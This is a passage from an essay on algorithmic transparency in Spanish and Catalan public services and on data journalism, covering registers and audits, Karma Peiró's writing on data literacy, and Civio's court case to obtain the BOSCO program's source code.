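Such a question won't always uncover discrimination either. Suppose a woman asks whether the bank would have accepted her if she were a man. If the program has no information about sex, the bank can truthfully answer that it would have made no difference. Yet the program may use facts that differ between men and women, such as years of part-time work. At the December debate, Carina Lopes of the Digital Future Society think tank gave the example of COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending. Its designers had left race out, but it penalised ethnic minorities through their social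 and economic circumstances. A single applicant can't detect this kind of bias from her own result, because it only shows up when the results of many people are compared.

In the same debate, the philosopher Daniel Innerarity called transparency a well-intentioned idea with limits. He said some secrecy is legitimate because it stops hackers from damaging a system, and that there is a great imbalance between engineers and users. He also saw people beginning to think of transparency as collective. This seriously challenges Peiró's emphasis on what each person can decide and demand. People who come to social services may be ill, in debt or afraid of someone at home. They are among those with the most at stake in the program's suggestions, but they have the least time to study them.

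### Simpler models, registers and audits

Using a simpler program is often the best way to deal with complexity. The Catalan authority recommends explainable algorithms over black boxes where they are feasible, but warns that simpler algorithms are usually somewhat less accurate. A hospital might well choose the complex program if it finds more tumours. The council's social services have less reason to do so, because they can't say how much accuracy they would lose with a simpler one until they know which kinds of help work.

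Many public bodies don't face this choice. Sara Suárez-Gonzalo, a communication researcher, told Jiménez Arandia that many of the systems used for sensitive matters such as managing public resources are not technically complex. In those cases, deep learning doesn't excuse the lack of an explanation. Paula Boet, an adviser to the council, added that simple systems are no less harmful. A crude points system that denies a family help is easy to explain but can still be unfair.

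Public registers would take some of the burden off individuals. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica*, note that people often use "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably, although they differ in law. In this case, the woman would learn from an explanation why the program suggested debt advice for her, while anyone could learn from a register that the council uses such a program. She has to know about the program before she can ask for an explanation, and a social worker may never mention it.

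The Valencian government has designed a register of the algorithms its administration uses and was putting it into practice in 2025. Ferrer-Sapena and Sánchez-Arnau explain that the aim is to make the administration, rather than individual users, responsible for control. Ferrer-Sapena and three other academics had already published advice for other public bodies in *Guía práctica ¿Cómo abrir los algoritmos públicos?* (Calabuig, Cotino and colleagues, 2024). In Catalonia, AOC, a public consortium for digital government, proposes that every digital service that uses AI should have an understandable report on its home page about how the system works and how it may affect people. People would come across the information there, which is better than having to look for it in a register. According to Canòdrom's *AI, Rights and Democracy*, Barcelona has also approved an internal protocol for introducing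 algorithmic systems, which may make officials more careful but doesn't by itself inform the public.

None of these measures would reveal whether the social services program treats women or immigrants worse, but an outside audit could, as the audits of RisCanvi showed for prisoners. Torrens told Peiró that the council had commissioned one from an external company because he thought the program's results were very likely skewed by family origin, sex or age. The auditors could take several thousand real records, change only the details that reveal the person's sex, and see whether the program suggests different help. They could also check whether it offers home care less often to women looking after a parent than to men doing the same. But to learn whether the help does any good, they would have to follow families for months after their visit, as the council did in B-Mincome, a two-year trial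 that gave an income to 950 households in poor districts.

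## What does she want journalists and the public to learn about data and algorithms?

Few citizens could run such an audit themselves, so they depend on others to demand it and explain the results. Peiró has wanted journalists to find and explain public data since at least 2013, though she was then thinking of budgets and official pardons, not algorithms.

### Data journalism and its sources

In *Introducció al periodisme de dades. Característiques, panoràmica i exemples* (2013), Peiró and Javier Guallar, who taught documentation in Barcelona, introduce data journalism to librarians and documentalists, who research and archive material for newsrooms. They define it as journalism that uses data, "and not other sources of information", as its basic raw material. The result may be an article, an interactive graphic or a dataset that readers can download and reuse.

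This definition is too narrow to cover their own best example, Offshore Leaks. For that project, 86 journalists from 46 countries spent a year and a half on 260 gigabytes of leaked files about companies in tax havens. Mar Cabra, who managed the data, sent documents to reporters, who checked them before writing anything. The files helped the reporters decide where to look, but the stories also needed other sources. Peiró and Guallar more or less concede this when they write that data alone don't tell stories and give no answers until someone explains them.

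They also write that anyone can use the searchable database of 100,000 companies that the project published to see who evades taxes, which is a mistake that data journalism ought to prevent. The database shows who is connected with an offshore company, and that may be legal. To show evasion, a reporter would also need to know what the person earned and declared.

Data journalists rarely have all the necessary skills, so Peiró and Guallar recommend mixed teams. Manuel Aristarán, a programmer at the Argentine newspaper *La Nación*, explained the idea at the Barcelona conference that Peiró and Cabra organised in May 2013. Journalists need someone to analyse the data and present them graphically, and programmers need someone to find the story in them. At the conference's hackathon, for example, one team set out to show how Spain spent European farm subsidies. Two journalists followed this up,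 expecting to find fields, and soon found that subsidies had gone to golf courses, parishes and private car parks.

Eva Belmonte, who reads Spain's official gazette every day and explains it on a blog, also spoke at the conference. She complained that journalism based on politicians' statements and self-interested leaks serves as a loudspeaker for those in power, "while data are objective". Peiró and Guallar quote her without objecting. Peiró's 2020 warning about biased data is probably the biggest change in her thinking between the two subjects, and it was an improvement.

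Belmonte was nearly right about her own material, though, because the gazette publishes every pardon, so a count of pardons under each government is about as objective as a figure can be. Police records are less objective, for the reason Baeza-Yates gave about heavily patrolled districts. A reporter who moves from pardons to police records has to ask how each record came to exist, which is also the first thing to ask about the data behind an algorithm.

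### Understanding a forecast

In the CCCB Lab essay *The Cambrian Age of Journalism*, Peiró calls for data processing to become democratic. Her opening example of what someone with no political standing can do by studying data is the American statistician Nate Silver. Before the 2012 presidential election, he gave Barack Obama a 90.9% chance of winning. Leading newspapers attacked him, but he stood by his forecast and correctly predicted the winner in all fifty states.

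It's a good story, but readers could draw the wrong lesson from it. Obama's victory doesn't prove that 90.9% was the right figure, since a forecaster who had said 60% would also have picked the winner. To judge a forecaster, we would have to collect many of their forecasts of about 90% and see whether roughly nine in ten came true. Silver also had some luck with the states. His final forecast for Florida was almost exactly even, so he could easily have picked the wrong winner there without making a mistake.

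The same test applies to scores that affect people's lives. If a program gives each of a hundred prisoners a 20% risk of reoffending, about twenty of them will reoffend if the scores are accurate. A single case, however shocking the crime, is almost no evidence about the program's accuracy. A journalist who understands this will ask for the whole group's results before writing that the algorithm failed.

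Peiró and Guallar were hopeful that ordinary people could learn to think in this way. They end their article with a prediction by the anthropologist Eudald Carbonell that citizens will stop saying "they told me that" and start saying "I know that". This seems too hopeful to me for large data sets, because most people who consult one still have to trust whoever compiled it.

### Who lacks data literacy

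In her 2022 article for Barcelona City Council, Peiró wrote that the pandemic had shown how hard it was to handle the "data mess" in every country. She blamed a lack of data literacy, above all in public administration but also in private companies. People like to call data the new oil, she wrote, but "no one has trained us" to use this fuel in daily life, so very few people know how to exploit the technology and even fewer know how to control it.

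Training would solve only part of this problem. Suppose one region counts infections by the date of the test and another by the date the laboratory reports the result. Staff in both regions may understand their own figures, but anyone who adds them together will get a misleading curve. The regions need a common rule and someone with the authority to impose it. Data literacy helps readers of the total notice that something is wrong.

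Officials also need it when they buy an automated decision system. A supplier may say its program is 95% accurate at detecting fraud in benefit claims. If only 2% of claims are fraudulent, a program that approved every claim would be 98% accurate and detect no fraud. An official who knows this will ask how many fraudulent claims the program finds and how many honest people it accuses.

### Workshops, a master's degree and gender violence

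Peiró's teaching has been more practical than her essays. According to CCCB Lab, the data journalism sessions in Barcelona included workshops on working with data and presentations of local projects. Barcelona Metròpolis' *Retrat de Karma Peiró* also describes her as teaching digital journalism and hypermedia reporting at Ramon Llull University, where she was already teaching journalism in 2013. In 2015 a network of local economic observatories recommended one of her articles on digital tools for visualising data, Peiró (2015), in *Visualitzant la complexitat del moment. Eines i experiències de comunicació digital*, so her audience extended beyond journalists.

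The master's degree in Visual Tools to Empower Citizens, which she co-directed, went further. In *From 0 to100* (2021), one participant describes it as a crash course taken from home, in which they returned to coding. This student could already design static graphics, so the account is better evidence of what a designer could gain from the course than of what a beginner could.

The ViT foundation, which ran the degree with the University of Girona's foundation, has two audiences. Peiró's biographies emphasise citizens, while datos.gob.es' *Science and technology* (2025), a listing on the Spanish government's open data portal, emphasises helping policy makers make better-informed decisions. A clear chart can serve both, but a policy maker may want one that helps to manage a service, while a citizen may want one that shows where the service fails.

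*Unprotected, in spite of Everything*, a research report Peiró co-wrote, belongs to the second kind. Her CCCB Lab biography says it uses data to make gender violence in Catalonia visible, with the aim of holding institutions to account. The biography gives no figures or method, so it is evidence only of what she thinks data are for.

Data on violence against women are hard to interpret because so much of the violence is never reported to the police. If 1,000 women suffer violence in one year and 20% report it, the police receive 200 reports. If 900 women suffer violence the next year and 30% report it, the police receive 270. Reports have risen by 35% although violence has fallen by 10%. A journalist with only the police figures would wrongly conclude that violence had risen. Surveys that ask women directly can help, as can figures on what happened after each report, such as how often a judge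 granted protection. Those later figures are also better evidence of whether the institutions did their job.

### What a reporter should ask about an algorithm

*Com s'informa sobre Intel·ligència Artificial?* (Aguiló and Zalduendo, 2023), a report for a Catalan media observatory and the federation Lafede.cat, comes closest to setting out what journalists should learn about algorithms. It combines advice from interviews with seven experts, including Peiró, into twenty recommendations, so any single recommendation is not necessarily hers. Peiró's 2013 article doesn't mention algorithms, and her 2022 article doesn't mention journalists.

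Aguiló and Zalduendo first examined 253 items about AI that seven news outlets published in the first half of 2022. About 73% mentioned only AI's benefits. About 42% cited an industry source, and half of those cited nobody else. Only 17% cited a civil society organisation. About 11% mentioned algorithmic bias, and 4% mentioned a lack of algorithmic transparency.

These percentages describe some outlets much better than others, since *La Vanguardia* supplied 107 of the items and *Ara* only three. An item that mentions only benefits isn't necessarily bad, since a short report on a new way of detecting tumours might reasonably leave out regulation. But a fifth of all the items rely on industry sources alone, so readers are probably getting a good deal of advertising.

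The recommendations would make a useful checklist, and most of the questions require persistence more than mathematics. Reporters should find out who paid for a system, which company won the contract, whether the tender documents are public and who is responsible if the system fails. They should ask where the data came from, who decided which data mattered and whether somebody has already tried the same technology elsewhere. They should also speak to the people the system affects and not rely on data alone, advice that corrects the narrow definition of 2013.

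### How Civio investigated BOSCO

Reporters can use such questions to investigate programs like BOSCO, which the Spanish government uses to check who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. When a household applies to an electricity company, the company enters the application into BOSCO, which checks it against official records and returns a result.

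Civio, a foundation that investigates public institutions, was already one of the main Spanish examples in Peiró and Guallar's article. It had brought together Belmonte and a computer scientist, David Cabo, the kind of mixed team Peiró and Guallar recommended. Civio had made an online tool to help people check whether they qualified for the discount, and then learned that people who seemed to qualify were being turned down.

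In 2018 Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. It made the request under the transparency law that Peiró and Guallar had been waiting for in 2013. Civio later complained to Spain's transparency council, which ruled in 2019 that the ministry should hand over the technical documents but could withhold the code as intellectual property.

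Civio found errors by comparing the documents with the legal conditions for the discount. It reported in May 2019 that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount, including some widowed pensioners and large families. This kind of check doesn't require reading code. For example, large families qualified at that time whatever they earned, so if a test shows the program refusing one because of its income, either the test or the program is wrong.

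Civio still wanted the code because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the result depends on ten true-or-false facts, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a table of fifty tests leaves more than 95% of them unchecked. With the code, an outside programmer could look for mistakes in all of them.

The authorities refused to publish the code, citing intellectual property and security risks. A court rejected Civio's claim in 2021, and the Audiencia Nacional, a higher court, rejected its appeal in 2024. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned these decisions and recognised Civio's right to the code. It held that neither objection justified the refusal, and that the public has a strong interest in checking a program that public bodies use to determine people's rights.

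The ruling should make it harder for other public bodies to refuse such requests automatically. But it would help less with a program that learned from past cases, like the one in Barcelona's social services, because a reporter would need its results as well as its code. Even BOSCO's code can't show how many households wrongly lost the discount, or whether the official records it used were correct.

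### What journalists want to learn, and what stops them

Civio's work required people who could read a decree, make a precise request for information, compare documents and, eventually, argue in court. Programming mattered most for the part Civio wasn't allowed to see. This is useful context for the survey in *Inteligencia artificial y algoritmos en el periodismo* (Niño Romero and Borges, 2025), which covered 126 working journalists in Spain and Latin America during the first half of 2024.

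In the survey, 88% of the journalists said they needed more training in algorithms and advanced technologies. Only 17.5% said they knew how social networks use algorithms to distribute news, while 51.6% said they partly knew and 31% said they didn't. The table shows which skills they considered essential, with the numbers of people calculated from the percentages.

| Skill | Share who considered it essential | Number of journalists |
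|---|---|---|
| Detecting bias | 49.2% | 62 |
| Analysing data | 46.8% | 59 |
| Using verification tools | 45.2% | 57 |
| Basic programming | 11.1% | 14 |

The first three skills are practically tied, with only five people separating the first from the third, but programming is much further behind. Niño Romero and Borges conclude that most journalists see no need for deep technical training. That may be sensible if a newsroom has a programmer to call on, as Peiró and Guallar recommended, but a freelance who works alone has nobody to ask.

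The sample also limits what the survey can show. Niño Romero and Borges chose participants for convenience, and journalists who already cared about AI may have been more willing to answer. They suggest that comparing the answers with earlier research helped make the results representative, but that comparison can't correct for the journalists who never received the questionnaire. The survey also measures what journalists say they know, and someone who says she can detect bias might still miss it in a table of loan refusals. The 88% is good evidence that these journalists wanted training, but weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

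Training won't help reporters much if they have no time to use it. In 2013 Peiró and Guallar noted that foreign newspapers had data teams, while most of their Spanish examples came from journalists working unpaid in their spare time. They thought publishers were using the economic crisis as an excuse not to invest. Ten years later, Aguiló and Zalduendo interviewed seven experts, including Peiró, who all agreed that journalism's structural problems strongly affect how it covers AI. Their report describes media companies that rely on freelancers in insecure work, and technology companies with large communications departments that are always ready to supply a source.

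Access has improved since 2013, when 53% of the requests citizens made through a Civio website received no answer. Some town halls published data then, but as PDF files that Belmonte called useless because a computer can't easily analyse them. Spain now has a transparency law and a Supreme Court ruling in favour of disclosure. But the BOSCO case took seven years from request to judgment, and few editors would keep a reporter on a story for that long.

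Funding for AI in the Catalan media is mostly for using it. Díaz-Noci (2025), in *Reptes de la IA per al periodisme*, reports that in September 2025 the Spanish government awarded 18 grants for media companies to adopt AI. The Godó group, which owns *La Vanguardia*, received the most, almost 1.7 million euros for four projects, including using AI to exploit its newspaper archives and translate articles into Catalan. *Sport* received money for an AI assistant and for laying out its print edition, and *Ara*'s publisher for a chatbot about cultural events. Díaz-Noci also finds that professional training is lacking and that researchers know little about how Catalan journalists use AI or what they think of it. A newsroom that learns to run these tools may become better at questioning other people's, but it would still need funding for investigations, which take months.
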